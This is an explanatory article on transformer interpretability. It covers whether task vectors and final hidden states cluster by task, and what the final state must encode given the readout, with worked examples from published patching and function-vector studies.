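# Task vectors and the final hidden state of a transformer decoder: do they cluster by task, and what do they encode?

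## What are task vectors and final hidden states?

A transformer decoder is the type of neural network behind most current language models, including the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Given a piece of text, it computes a probability for every token (a word or fragment of one) that could come next. In doing so, it produces many vectors, called hidden states. In 2023, several research groups found that some of these vectors, called task vectors, can replace a prompt's examples of a task. When a researcher copies a task vector into the model's run on a single word, the model will often translate the word or give its opposite, depending on the task in the original prompt, even though the new text contains no instruction or example.

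Published task vectors come mostly from the middle layers. The final hidden state is the last vector before the prediction, and the model computes next-token probabilities from it alone. Results on the middle layers don't show whether final states also cluster by task, or whether they encode anything about the task beyond the upcoming answer.

### One prompt, step by step

The natural continuation of "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Italy →" is "Rome". To produce it, a model first needs the prompt cut into tokens by a program called a tokenizer. If each word, arrow and comma becomes one token, this prompt has ten. Real tokenizers can split a word into several tokens, and *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) counts four for "Colosseum" in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The model then looks up a vector for each token in a table that it learned in training. In Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open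 model used in *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026), each vector has 2,560 entries and passes through 34 layers.

Each layer works in two steps, which *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes in full. In the attention step, small units called attention heads move information between positions. A head at the last arrow scores how well that position matches each position up to and including it, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up transformed copies of the vectors at those positions, each multiplied by its weight. A head with most of its weight on "Italy" therefore brings information about Italy to the arrow. In the feed-forward step, two matrices with a non-linear function between them transform the vector at each position separately.

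Both steps add their output to the vector that is already there. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write the update at the last position as

h(l) = h(l−1) + m(l) + a(l,1) + … + a(l,J)

where h(l) is the hidden state after layer l, m(l) is the feed-forward output and a(l,j) is the output of attention head j out of J. Follow the equation down to the bottom, and the hidden state at any height is the token's original vector plus everything that the layers so far have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. They point out that a contribution persists unless a later layer actively deletes it, for example by adding its negative. So task information from the middle of the network could survive to the top, or a later layer could wipe it out, and the architecture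 alone does not settle which.

All three arrows in the prompt start from the same looked-up vector, so attention heads must bring any information about capitals or Italy to the last arrow from earlier positions. A causal mask prevents every head from reading later tokens, so the hidden states at the second arrow contain no information from the "Tokyo" that follows it. Only the last position has access to the whole prompt, so *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) treats it as the natural place for any computation that depends on the full input.

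A hidden state thus has two coordinates, a layer and a position. Ten tokens and 34 layers make 340 hidden states, on a grid with one column per token and one row per layer:

| Layer | France | → | Paris | , | Japan | → | Tokyo | , | Italy | → |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 (last) | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | **F** |
| … | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · |
| 17 | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | **T** |
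| … | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · |
| 1 | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · |

F marks the final hidden state. T marks a state halfway up the same column, roughly where researchers have found most task vectors. A phrase like "the last hidden state" could mean any state in the top row or the last column, but only F is in both. The same layer number can also refer to different relative depths in different models. Among the 18 models in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026), GPT-OSS 20B has 24 layers and Llama 70B has 80, so layer 20 is near the top of the first and a quarter of the way up the second.

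Two more operations turn F into a prediction. For the Qwen-2.5 models, *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) gives them as

probabilities = softmax(RMSNorm(h(L)) · W)

with L the number of layers. RMSNorm, the final normalisation, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then rescales each entry by a learned factor. W is the unembedding matrix, which has one column for every token in the vocabulary. The product is one score per token, the logits, and softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total, so that they become probabilities. If all goes well, "Rome" comes out on top.

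The model applies the same readout to the top cell of every column, so it also predicts what follows "Japan →" in the middle of the prompt. Of these top cells, only F is used to predict the token after the prompt. Because the attention heads in each layer take their input from the layer below, no head uses the top row, and a final hidden state feeds only into the readout. Once the model has produced "Rome", that token gets its own column and becomes the new last position, so F determines only the first token of a longer answer.

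### What counts as a task

In in-context learning, a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay the same. For example, a prompt might list two countries with their capitals and then Italy, without an instruction to name capitals. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) describes in-context learning as learning a mapping from demonstrations. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) formally defines a task as a function f from a set of inputs to a set of outputs. A prompt with k examples lists the pairs x₁, f(x₁) through xₖ, f(xₖ), followed by a test input whose output the model has to supply. In the capitals example, k is two, f maps a country to its capital, and the test input is Italy.

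Two examples do not determine f, though. Paris, Tokyo and Rome are all the largest cities of their countries as well as the capitals, so a model that had inferred "largest city" instead of "capital" would give the same answer. A country like Australia, whose capital is not its largest city, would distinguish the two rules. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence about which task a hidden state holds, if it holds one.

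Other studies define "task" differently. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) defines a task as a dataset together with a loss function, so MNIST and SVHN, two collections of digit images, are two tasks even though both involve recognising digits. Elsewhere a task can be a broad skill such as arithmetic, or a type of instruction such as "summarise this".

The meaning of a cluster of hidden states depends a good deal on how a task is defined. If each dataset is a task, states may cluster only because the prompts in a dataset share a layout or subject. If a task is a skill, one cluster may contain dozens of different mappings. If a task is an instruction type, states may cluster because the prompts share a few words.

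Even when tasks are defined as mappings, naming capitals and naming antonyms differ in vocabulary as well as in rule, since a capital-city prompt is full of place names and the next token is another one. Yang and colleagues largely avoid this confound in one of their synthetic settings, where they train small transformers from scratch on the nine functions (a·x + b) mod 1000, where a is 1, 2 or 3 and b is 0, 1 or 2. All nine take their inputs and outputs from the same thousand tokens, so vocabulary could explain little of any grouping by task.

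### Two meanings of "task vector"

Ilharco and colleagues coined the term for something that is not a hidden state at all. They fine-tuned a model on a task and subtracted the old weights from the new ones:

τ = θ(fine-tuned) − θ(pre-trained)

Adding the task vector τ to the original weights gives the fine-tuned model, and subtracting it makes the model worse at the task. In one experiment, fine-tuning GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracting the resulting vector from the original weights reduced the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%.

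Hendel and colleagues borrowed the name a year later for a hidden state at the final arrow in an intermediate layer, and acknowledged in a footnote that they were overloading it. The two objects share a motivation but little else. For a Llama model with eight billion parameters, the weight-space vector has about eight billion entries and changes the model's behaviour on every prompt, while a hidden state has 4,096 entries and belongs to one position in one run. Both uses are current. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025), for example, defines a task vector as a difference of weights. Only the hidden-state kind is relevant to whether hidden states cluster.

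Task vectors of the activation kind also vary. Todd and colleagues build what they call a function vector by averaging the output of each of a few causally important attention heads over many prompts for the same task, then adding up the averages. Because the heads sit in several layers, a function vector does not correspond to any single cell of the grid.

### What it means to encode a task

Suppose someone reports that the state at T encodes the capital-city task. That could be any of three claims, and they need different evidence.

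The weakest claim is that an outside observer can decode the task from the state. The usual test is a linear probe, a classifier that learns to predict a label (here the task) from a weighted sum of the state's entries. Researchers also plot the states in two dimensions with t-SNE, which tries to keep near neighbours close together, and look for separate clusters, although such plots can mislead. Decodability is an easy test to pass. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews studies in which probes extracted significant information even from randomised versions of a network. Final hidden states raise a more specific concern. If F encodes only that "Rome" comes next, a probe can still separate the capitals task from the antonyms task, because Rome is a city.

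Belinkov's main criticism of probes is that researchers train them separately from the model, so a probe's success doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe finds. Activation patching tests this directly by replacing a hidden state in one run with the state from another and checking whether the output changes. Zahedi and colleagues gave a model five country–capital examples followed by "Russia", then replaced the hidden state at "Russia" with the one from the same prompt ending in "Japan". Patching at layers up to 21 changed the answer to "Tokyo". From layer 22 on, the answer stayed "Moscow" because later positions already carried it. Lincroft and colleagues note that a changed answer shows only that the patched state was sufficient to produce the other behaviour in that context.

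A model does not always use information that can be decoded from its hidden states. Zahedi and colleagues also gave Gemma two-step questions, such as the capital of the state containing Dallas. The intermediate fact, "Texas", could be decoded both at the city's name and at the last position. Swapping it at the city's name could redirect the answer 92 to 98% of the time, but the model did not use it at the last position.

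Whether unused information counts as a representation depends partly on how the word is defined. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes research programmes with different definitions. In some, any information correlated with the world counts. In others, the information must be in a usable format, for which linear decodability is the standard sign. Stricter programmes require it to have a causal role. Harding's criteria, discussed in *Representation in large language models* (2025), are among the strict ones and also require that the state be able to misrepresent things. The strict definition is very narrow at F because only the readout follows, so information there is used only if it affects the logits.

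The remaining sense is that a state gives high scores to words that name the task. The logit lens tests for this by applying the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix to a state from an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between, and listing the tokens with the highest scores. When Hendel and colleagues applied it to their country–capital vector from LLaMA 13B, the top ten tokens included words that describe the task, such as "capital", "cities" and "administrative". They also included "Paris", "Madrid" and "London", which belong to the task's output space, the set of tokens that can be correct answers.

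A hidden state can contain information that a lens reads poorly. On antonym prompts, Zahedi and colleagues changed the answer in 80% of cases by copying in the whole state at the query word. Yet a refined variant of the logit lens ranked query words only about 200th at their own position in layer 4.

At the final hidden state, F, the logit lens is the model's own readout, so the name of the task cannot rank first there when the model's top prediction is correct. If "capital" scored highest at F, the model's top prediction after "Italy →" would be "capital" instead of "Rome". The task name can still rank lower, such as second or tenth.

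## Where in the network were task vectors found?

Hendel et al. and Todd et al. published their results in the same year and used the same basic design. Both groups took a vector from a run with examples in its prompt, inserted it into a run without examples, and tested at which layers this made the model perform the task. Both worked at the last position, but they extracted different vectors and inserted them differently, which matters when comparing their numbers.

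### Extraction with a dummy query

Hendel and colleagues started from a hypothesis about how in-context learning works. When a transformer T runs on examples S and a query x, its output could depend on the two in any way at all. It might, for instance, compare the query with each example and imitate the nearest one. The hypothesis is that the computation splits into two stages:

T([S, x]) = f(x; θ), where θ = A(S)

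In the first stage, A, the lower layers turn the examples into a vector θ that does not depend on the query. In the second stage, f, the upper layers apply θ to the query without using the examples directly. The proposed θ is the hidden state at the last arrow token after some layer L.

An ordinary run can't test this, because the last arrow has access to the examples and the query at every layer. The state after layer L may already contain information about the query, and the layers above L may still draw on the examples. The procedure closes both routes. For the capitals prompt in the grid above, it would go as follows:

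1. Run the model on "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Italy →". Italy is a dummy query, and its answer is of no interest.
2. Save the hidden state at the last arrow after layer L.
3. Start a second run on "Russia →" alone.
4. At layer L, overwrite the state at the arrow with the saved one, and let the remaining layers finish.
5. Check whether the top prediction is "Moscow".

The saved state contains nothing about Russia because Russia was not in the first prompt, and the second prompt has no examples. So if the model outputs "Moscow", the upper layers must have combined the saved state with information about Russia, which they can still read at the neighbouring position. The researchers also tried blocking attention to the query instead of using a dummy, but that worked poorly.

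### The layer sweep and its results

The experiment covered 18 tasks: six algorithmic ones on letters and lists, four translation tasks, four linguistic tasks such as forming plurals, and four that need factual knowledge. All have single-token answers. The seven models were LLaMA with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, and the open models GPT-J with 6 billion and Pythia with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion.

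The hypothesis does not specify the layer L, so Hendel and colleagues tried different layers and measured accuracy on a development set. Accuracy peaked at an intermediate layer in every model. They describe the peak as being at a similar layer regardless of model size or layer count. This is a little odd if relative depth matters, because LLaMA 7B has 32 layers and LLaMA 30B has 60, so the same layer number is almost twice as far up the smaller model in relative terms. "Middle layers" is therefore a loose description, and applying an exact fraction of depth from one model to another would be risky.

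At the best layer, patching kept around 80 to 90% of the accuracy of ordinary in-context learning. With no examples and no patch, the models reached only 10 to 20%. The averages hide a lot of variation between tasks, as these results for LLaMA 13B show:

| Task | Example | No examples | Patched vector | Full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present to past tense | go → went | 1% | 100% | 98% |
| Next letter | a → b | 31% | 100% | 94% |
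| Country to capital | France → Paris | 17% | 84% | 86% |
| Antonyms | happy → sad | 19% | 74% | 80% |
| Last item of a list | a,b,c → c | 7% | 70% | 92% |
| French to English | bonjour → hello | 25% | 54% | 72% |
| First item of a list | a,b,c → a | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| Mean of all 18 tasks | | 15% | 79% | 87% |

Patching in one vector works as well as giving the examples for past tenses, but loses a good part of their benefit for translation from French. The loss is much larger for Pythia 2.8B on English to Spanish, where it scores 26% with the patch and 76% with the full prompt. Some tasks evidently depend on more than a single state at a single layer.

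The result also leaves open whether the upper layers use the examples when they have them, because in the patched run they have none. To check this, Hendel and colleagues gave a model examples of one task and patched in the vector of a conflicting task with the same kind of input. Given examples that changed present tense to past, the model produced the past tense 96% of the time without a patch, but after a patch with the gerund vector it produced the gerund 95% of the time. With next-letter examples and a vector for capitalising letters, it capitalised 77% of the time, and with last-item examples and a first-item vector, it chose the first item 78% of the time.

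The list result is the weakest of these. LLaMA 7B returns the first item of a list 87% of the time without any examples, so a patch that only disrupted the last-item task might have much the same effect. Disruption alone would not explain the gerunds or capital letters, which the model never produced without examples. Three pairs of tasks is a small sample, but on these pairs the patched state had clearly more influence on the output than the examples did.

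### Clusters at the patching layer

If θ represents the task, it should stay roughly the same when the examples and the dummy query change. Hendel and colleagues extracted 50 vectors per task from LLaMA 7B, each with a different choice of examples and dummy query, and plotted them with t-SNE. Every task formed its own cluster, and tasks of the same category tended to lie near each other. Histograms of the distances between vectors also showed that vectors for the same task were closer together than vectors for different tasks, which is useful evidence because t-SNE can exaggerate gaps.

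These points are hidden states from the intermediate layer used for patching (T in the grid, not F), so the plot is not evidence that final hidden states cluster by task.

Because the dummy query varied, the upcoming answer varied too. The capitals cluster, for example, would contain states leading to "Rome" and states leading to other cities. A cluster therefore can't represent one particular answer, though it could represent a type of answer or the vocabulary of the prompt. Pairs of tasks like next letter and previous letter, which take the same inputs and have the same possible outputs, also had separate clusters, which would be hard to explain by vocabulary alone.

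### Building a function vector from attention heads

Todd and colleagues began with a similar experiment. They averaged the hidden state at the last position over many antonym prompts and added the average to the hidden state in a run with no examples. Doing this at layer 12 of GPT-J's 28 layers made the model produce the correct antonym 24.3% of the time. They then looked for the attention heads that had brought the task information to the last position.

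The first step is to run the model on prompts with ten correct examples each and average the output of every head at the last position. For head j in layer l and task t, with a set Pₜ of 100 prompts,

ā(l,j,t) = (1/|Pₜ|) · Σ a(l,j)(p), summed over the prompts p in Pₜ

Next, they shuffle the answers in the examples, so that each input appears with a random output and the prompt no longer demonstrates a rule. While the model runs on a shuffled prompt p̃, they replace the output of one head with its average from the correct prompts. The causal indirect effect of the head is the change in the probability of the correct answer y:

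CIE(l,j) = P(y | p̃, with a(l,j) set to ā(l,j,t)) − P(y | p̃)

Averaging this over prompts and tasks gives the average indirect effect. The values are small. The best head in GPT-J scores about 0.053, so replacing its output raises the probability of the correct answer by about five percentage points on average. In the last step, they take the set 𝒜 of heads with the highest scores and add up their average outputs:

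v(t) = Σ ā(l,j,t), summed over the heads in 𝒜

Todd and colleagues used the same attention heads for every task, and only the heads' average outputs differ between tasks. They used 10 of the 448 heads in GPT-J and 100 of the 5,120 in Llama 2 70B. Most of these heads are in the early-middle or middle layers, and at the last position they attend mainly to the answers in the examples ("Paris" and "Tokyo" in the capitals prompt).

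Shuffling is a good baseline because a shuffled prompt still shows the format and the kind of answer expected. Averaged over six tasks, GPT-J gets 39.1% right on shuffled prompts, compared with 5.5% with no examples. A head that supplied only the format or the set of likely answers would add little to a shuffled prompt. The baseline doesn't perfectly separate this information from knowledge of the task, since a model can sometimes guess a task even from wrong labels.

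### How well function vectors transfer

To test a function vector, Todd and colleagues added it to the hidden state at the last position, about a third of the way up the model. They did not overwrite the state. The table gives the average accuracy over six tasks on prompts without examples:

| Model | Layer | No vector | Average hidden state | Function vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 9 of 28 | 5.5% | 9.5% | 57.5% |
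| GPT-NeoX 20B | 15 of 44 | 6.7% | not reported | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 26 of 80 | 8.2% | not reported | 83.8% |

These figures count only queries the model answers correctly when given ten examples, so they are best read as the share of the model's existing ability that the vector recovers. Including the other queries changed the GPT-J results only slightly. On 34 other tasks, the function vector reached 46.1% in GPT-J and 74.2% in Llama 2 70B.

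The 9.5% for average hidden states and Hendel's much higher result come from quite different interventions. Hendel and colleagues replaced the hidden state and searched for the best layer, which raised GPT-J's accuracy on capitals from 19% to 72%, close to the 80% it reached with examples. The 9.5% comes from adding an average hidden state at one fixed layer, chosen because function vectors work well there. It allows a fair comparison between two vectors inserted in the same way, but it doesn't measure how much task information the hidden state contains.

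Function vectors also work in text unlike the prompts they came from. Across 20 other prompt templates, adding a function vector raised GPT-J's average accuracy without examples from 6.2% to 40.0%. The effect was sometimes larger in ordinary sentences. When a sentence began by asking what a word means, the antonym vector raised the rate at which GPT-J gave the word's antonym from 1.5% to 55.2%. With the English–French vector, the model completed "The word 'daily' means" with "tous les jours". For some other prompts, it continued in French after the translation, so the vector's effect went beyond the one-word task it came from.

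### Why the effect disappears at late layers

Todd and colleagues also added the same function vector at one layer at a time. Accuracy was highest when they added it at early and middle layers, and dropped sharply at later ones, to near zero on many tasks. The drop came after layer 48 of 80 in Llama 2 70B, and around layers 20 to 25 of 40 in the 13B version. It was steeper in larger models. In GPT-J, however, accuracy stayed fairly flat across layers on some tasks that ask for an item already in the prompt.

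Their explanation is that the vector triggers a computation in later layers and does not itself contain the result. If it directly raised the scores of the right words, the residual stream would carry it to the readout equally well from any layer. For example, suppose adding a fixed vector v to the representation of "big" gave that of "small". To work as an antonym vector, v would also have to turn "small" back into "big". Adding v twice would then change nothing, which is possible only if v is zero. Yet one antonym vector does work in both directions when there are enough layers above it, so those layers must do more than pass it along.

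Adding the function vector at late layers no longer triggers the task, but the hidden states there may still contain information about the task. The sweep adds the same vector at every layer, and that vector comes mostly from heads in the middle of the network. The experiment therefore tests whether the remaining layers can use this vector, without examining the states that the model itself produces at late layers.

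The other sweep does take states from late layers, since Hendel and colleagues saved and overwrote at the same layer, but the method itself causes the failure there. Patching at the last layer inserts F from the run on "Italy →", and only the readout follows, so the model will predict "Rome" for Russia and every other country. Accuracy would be close to zero even if F held a perfect description of the task, because no layers remain to combine that description with the new query. The same problem occurs in a milder form a few layers earlier.

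The layers at which a task vector works also depend on how the vector was obtained. In *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) trained task vectors directly instead of extracting them. They added a vector to the hidden state at the last position of a prompt without examples and adjusted it by gradient descent to make the correct answers more probable, without changing the model's weights. In Llama-3.1-8B, trained vectors at layer 16 of 32 gave an average accuracy of 83.5% over seven datasets, compared with about 37 to 38% for vectors extracted by the two 2023 methods. At late layers, the extracted vectors degraded severely, while the trained ones declined but still worked to some extent. They conclude that the results challenge the idea of a critical depth beyond which a model cannot use a task vector.

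Early and late vectors work differently, however. On a dataset of film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", the researchers compared a vector trained at layer 8 with one trained at layer 24. The layers above the early vector gradually rotated its effect towards the directions that raise the scores of the two labels. The late vector already pointed in those directions and raised the scores directly. Adding a vector near the top does much less than trigger a computation. It gives roughly the same boost to the same tokens for every query, which may be enough if the hidden state already favours the right label and the two labels only have to be raised above other words.

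The success of a trained late vector also does not prove that the model normally has such a vector in its late layers, since gradient descent built the trained vector from correct answers. Injection experiments do not establish whether the model's own late states contain task information. Reading the states directly is a better approach. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) finds that states near the top of the network still carry information about the task, although projecting them linearly can't isolate it as a direction of its own any more.

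### How task vectors form in training

Hendel and colleagues left open how a model constructs a task vector. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that the vector is a linear combination of the examples that precede it in the prompt. This conjecture describes how the vector forms in a single run. The best evidence from real language models about how they acquire this ability during training concerns the attention heads.

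Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the heads that carry function vectors with induction heads, an older candidate explanation for in-context learning. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, which lets the model continue a repeated sequence. In 12 models of up to seven billion parameters, they disabled heads of each type by replacing their outputs with an average over all the tasks. On prompts with ten examples, disabling function-vector heads reduced accuracy far more than disabling induction heads. In models above a billion parameters, disabling induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as disabling random heads, provided that the strongest function-vector heads stayed intact. These results are evidence that models rely on function-vector heads in ordinary runs, whereas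 the transfer experiments show only that a function vector is enough to trigger a task.

The two types of head also appear at different times in training. Yin and Steinhardt examined checkpoints of seven Pythia models over 143,000 training steps. Induction heads emerged at around step 1,000, and function-vector heads emerged at around step 16,000, slightly deeper in the network. Many function-vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training, but no function-vector head later became an induction head. Yin and Steinhardt favor the explanation that learning induction helps the model develop the more effective function-vector mechanism. They concede that this doesn't account for function-vector heads that never had high induction scores.

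Task vectors can form in small transformers trained from scratch without any natural language. Yang, Lin and colleagues trained such models on three families of functions: linear functions of a six-number input, sine functions of the same inputs, and the nine modular functions described earlier. For the linear family, they used a model with only three layers. They extracted a vector from each of 50 prompts containing examples, then inserted the average into a run with just a query. The mean squared error was about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for random guessing. This was still worse than ordinary in-context learning, and vectors from a single prompt did no better than chance.

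In small models trained from scratch, Yang, Lin and colleagues found no task vector by any of four extraction methods when a separator, like the arrow in Hendel's prompts, stood between each input and output. When inputs and outputs simply alternated, task information collected at the output tokens. The researchers suggest that a language model has learned from its training text what an arrow means and can summarise the task there, whereas for the small models the arrow is just an extra token. The role of the output tokens fits with the attention pattern in GPT-J, where the important heads attend to the answers in the examples.

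The layer also depended on the task. It was usually the second layer for linear functions in the three-layer model and the third for sine functions in a six-layer model. For the modular functions it was a late layer, most often the fifth. These late-layer vectors are close in depth to the final hidden state used for prediction, but they are at a different token position. They are at the output token of an example, where later tokens can attend to them, while the model makes its prediction at the query.

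Adding layers did not make the task vectors clearer. With five or six layers on the linear task, no single layer consistently held a usable vector, even though the models could still learn the task from examples. Yang, Lin and colleagues suggest that a larger model may compute the solution directly from the examples and rely less on a stored intermediate description of the task. Wider hidden states made task vectors less distinct for the linear and sine functions but clearer for the modular ones.

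It is also possible to choose the location in advance. Yang, Lin and colleagues added a second term to the training loss:

loss = error on the query after the examples + error on a fresh query given only the hidden state from layer l

The second term penalises the model unless the state at the chosen layer l is enough to perform the task. In eight-layer models with ordinary training, an extracted vector performed almost at chance. With the extra term, it performed nearly as well as ordinary in-context learning when l was an intermediate or late layer, but not when l was the first layer. Accuracy on normal prompts stayed about the same. On the modular task, the models trained with the extra term also performed much better when the examples switched from one function to another partway through the prompt.

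## What must the final hidden state encode?

The effect of a middle-layer task vector depends on all the layers above it, but the final hidden state passes only through the readout, which is a normalisation, one matrix multiplication and a softmax. The readout is simple enough that we can work out on paper what the state must contain.

### Running the readout backwards

Write h for the final hidden state and n = norm(h) for the normalised version. It is convenient here to turn the unembedding matrix W on its side, so that each token has a row instead of a column. Then

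logits = W · norm(h) = W · n

and the logit of token a is the dot product of its row w(a) with n. The total that softmax divides by cancels in the ratio of two probabilities, which leaves

log p(a) − log p(b) = (w(a) − w(b)) · n

Each pair of probabilities therefore gives one linear equation for n. If n has d entries, d independent equations determine it, and these exist whenever the differences between rows of W span the d-dimensional space. In that case, the normalised final state and the next-token distribution determine each other.

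*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) calls this requirement, together with a matching one on the hidden states, the diversity condition. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) points out that GPT-2 easily meets the condition because it has about 50,000 tokens and at most a few thousand dimensions. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) proves a practical version of the result, in which the log-ratios of just d suitably chosen tokens to one reference token are a linear transformation of the final state.

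*All or None* (2024) gives an example with three tokens where the condition fails. Their rows are (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). Every row begins with 1, so the first entry of the state adds the same amount to all three logits, and softmax cancels it. A model could store the name of the task in that entry without changing its predictions.

Real models come close to this in a few directions. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) reports the singular values of GPT-2 Small's unembedding matrix, which measure how strongly the matrix responds to different directions in its input. The model has 768 dimensions, and the singular values are close to zero from about the 755th on. The state can therefore move in roughly a dozen directions with almost no direct effect on the logits.

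### What the normalisation discards

RMSNorm removes the length of a vector, so h and 2h give exactly the same prediction. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) describes this geometrically: the normalisation moves every state onto a sphere, keeping its direction, and the learned rescaling and W then stretch the sphere into an ellipsoid. Removing the length discards only one number out of 4,096 in a Llama model with eight billion parameters. LayerNorm, the older variant in GPT-2, also subtracts the mean of the entries, which removes a second number.

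The length of h still affects the output indirectly. Stolfo and colleagues found neurons in the last layer that write almost entirely into directions that W maps to nearly zero. Their output makes h longer, so the normalisation shrinks its other components and the logits move closer together. The model becomes less confident, but the ranking of the tokens hardly changes. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that disabling three such neurons in GPT-2 Medium lowered the entropy of the predictions by over 3% and changed the loss by only 0.1%.

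Everything else in the state has to appear in the probabilities, but the state can still hold a lot of information. A Llama state has 4,096 entries, which take up 65,536 bits at 16 bits each. Picking one token from a vocabulary of about 128,000 takes 17 bits, so a 100-token prompt needs only about 1,700 bits.

Most of that room is in tokens that the model will almost never output. Suppose an irrelevant token's probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million. Its log-ratio to the top token changes by 6.9, so the state moves substantially. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure of the difference between two distributions, changes by less than 0.00001 because it weights each token by its probability.

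Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Inversion*, observed this in practice. They took 100 Wikipedia texts, replaced one word in the first sentence with a synonym, and compared the model's next-token distributions at increasing distances from the swap. The KL divergence decayed towards zero, but the distributions still differed when compared bit by bit at 16-bit precision. They kept a trace of the old word in probabilities too small to affect what the model writes.

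Near-identical behaviour is therefore weak evidence about the geometry of final states. In their 2025 paper, Nielsen and colleagues prove that two models can be arbitrarily close in KL divergence while no linear transformation maps the states of one onto those of the other. In the follow-up paper, they trained one student model to match a teacher's output distributions on images by KL divergence, and another to match its logits. Attributes that a linear classifier could read from the teacher's last representations were still readable in the student trained on logits, but mostly not in the one trained on KL divergence. Presumably two language models with the same accuracy on a set of tasks could also differ in how well their final states separate those tasks.

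### What this means for tasks

If two tasks produce the same next-token distribution, they share a single normalised final state (given the spanning condition), so no probe or plot of those states can distinguish them. For example, with Italy as the input, the answer to both "capital" and "largest city" is Rome. The model's middle layers might encode which of the two tasks the examples demonstrate, but the final state retains this information only if it changes some next-token probability, for instance by making Milan a more likely second choice under one task than under the other.

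The final hidden state holds a whole ranking of tokens, not just the top one. Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Beyond the Top-1*, found that in GPT-2 XL the top token tends to settle first, the second-ranked token in a later layer, then the third, and so on. The same tendency appears in an untrained model, so it isn't evidence that training has put anything useful in the lower ranks.

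The equation also shows why patching cannot transfer a task at the last layer, as in the layer sweep described earlier. With a donor run's final state in place, the output is

probabilities = softmax(W · norm(h(donor)))

and the recipient's question appears nowhere in it. The model reproduces the donor's distribution down to the last improbable token. Success at making the model say "Rome" is therefore no evidence that the state carries the task of naming capitals.

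In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) transplanted states this way between unrelated texts in GPT-J. For example, they took the state at the end of "Madison Square Garden is located in", inserted it at the same layer into a generic prompt, and checked whether the model produced "New" and then "York". The second word is the informative one, since a final-layer transplant guarantees the first. Accuracy on the second word peaked at over 48%, using states from the middle layers and a prompt optimised to bring out the information. A last-layer transplant cannot help the model produce "York", because no later position reads the last layer's states.

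### A two-dimensional example

A toy model with two-dimensional states and six tokens shows how clusters by task can arise from answers alone. Its unembedding matrix has these rows:

| Token | Row of W |
|---|---|
| Paris | (2, 1) |
| Rome | (2, −1) |
| euro | (−2, 1) |
| yen | (−2, −1) |
| A | (0, 2) |
| B | (0, −2) |

The model answers questions about capitals and currencies, which are either open-ended or multiple choice with options A and B. Suppose its normalised final states are as follows.

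| Question | State | Most likely | Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of France | (1.5, 1.5) | Paris, 78% | A, 17% |
| Capital of Italy | (1.5, −1.5) | Rome, 78% | B, 17% |
| Currency of France | (−1.5, 1.5) | euro, 78% | A, 17% |
| Currency of Japan | (−1.5, −1.5) | yen, 78% | B, 17% |
| Either topic, option A correct | (0, 2) | A, 78% | Paris and euro, 11% each |
| Either topic, option B correct | (0, −2) | B, 78% | Rome and yen, 11% each |

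For the capital of France, the logits are 4.5 for Paris, 3 for A, 1.5 for Rome, −1.5 for euro, −3 for B and −4.5 for yen, and softmax gives the percentages in the table. We can also recover the hidden state from these percentages. The rows for Paris and Rome differ by (0, 2), so the log-ratio of their probabilities, which is 3, is twice the hidden state's second coordinate, and that coordinate must be 1.5. The rows for Paris and euro differ by (4, 0), so their log-ratio of 6 gives 1.5 for the first coordinate.

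On the open questions, the states separate by task. Both capital states have a first coordinate of 1.5, and both currency states have −1.5. The task means are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), and a linear probe would identify the task every time. But the first coordinate only raises the logits of city names or currency names. It represents the output space, and the model doesn't need to hold a rule such as "name the capital" at this point.

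In the multiple-choice versions of the same two tasks, the states of both tasks fall on the same two points, one for each answer letter. If A and B are correct equally often, both task means are at (0, 0), and no probe can identify the task better than chance. The model may still have understood the questions equally well in both formats.

An unbalanced answer key would spoil this test. If A were correct for 70% of the capital questions and 30% of the currency questions, the task means would move apart to (0, 0.8) and (0, −0.8). A probe could then classify the task correctly 70% of the time from the answer letter alone.

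Patching works as the equation predicts. Copying the state (1.5, 1.5) into a question about the Japanese currency makes the model answer "Paris" with 78% probability. Inserting the mean capital state (1.5, 0) after the normalisation gives "Paris" and "Rome" a probability of 47.5% each, whatever the question. Averaging the donor states removes the particular answer but keeps the set of possible answers, so the mean state might look like a task vector in a test that only counts how often the model names a city.

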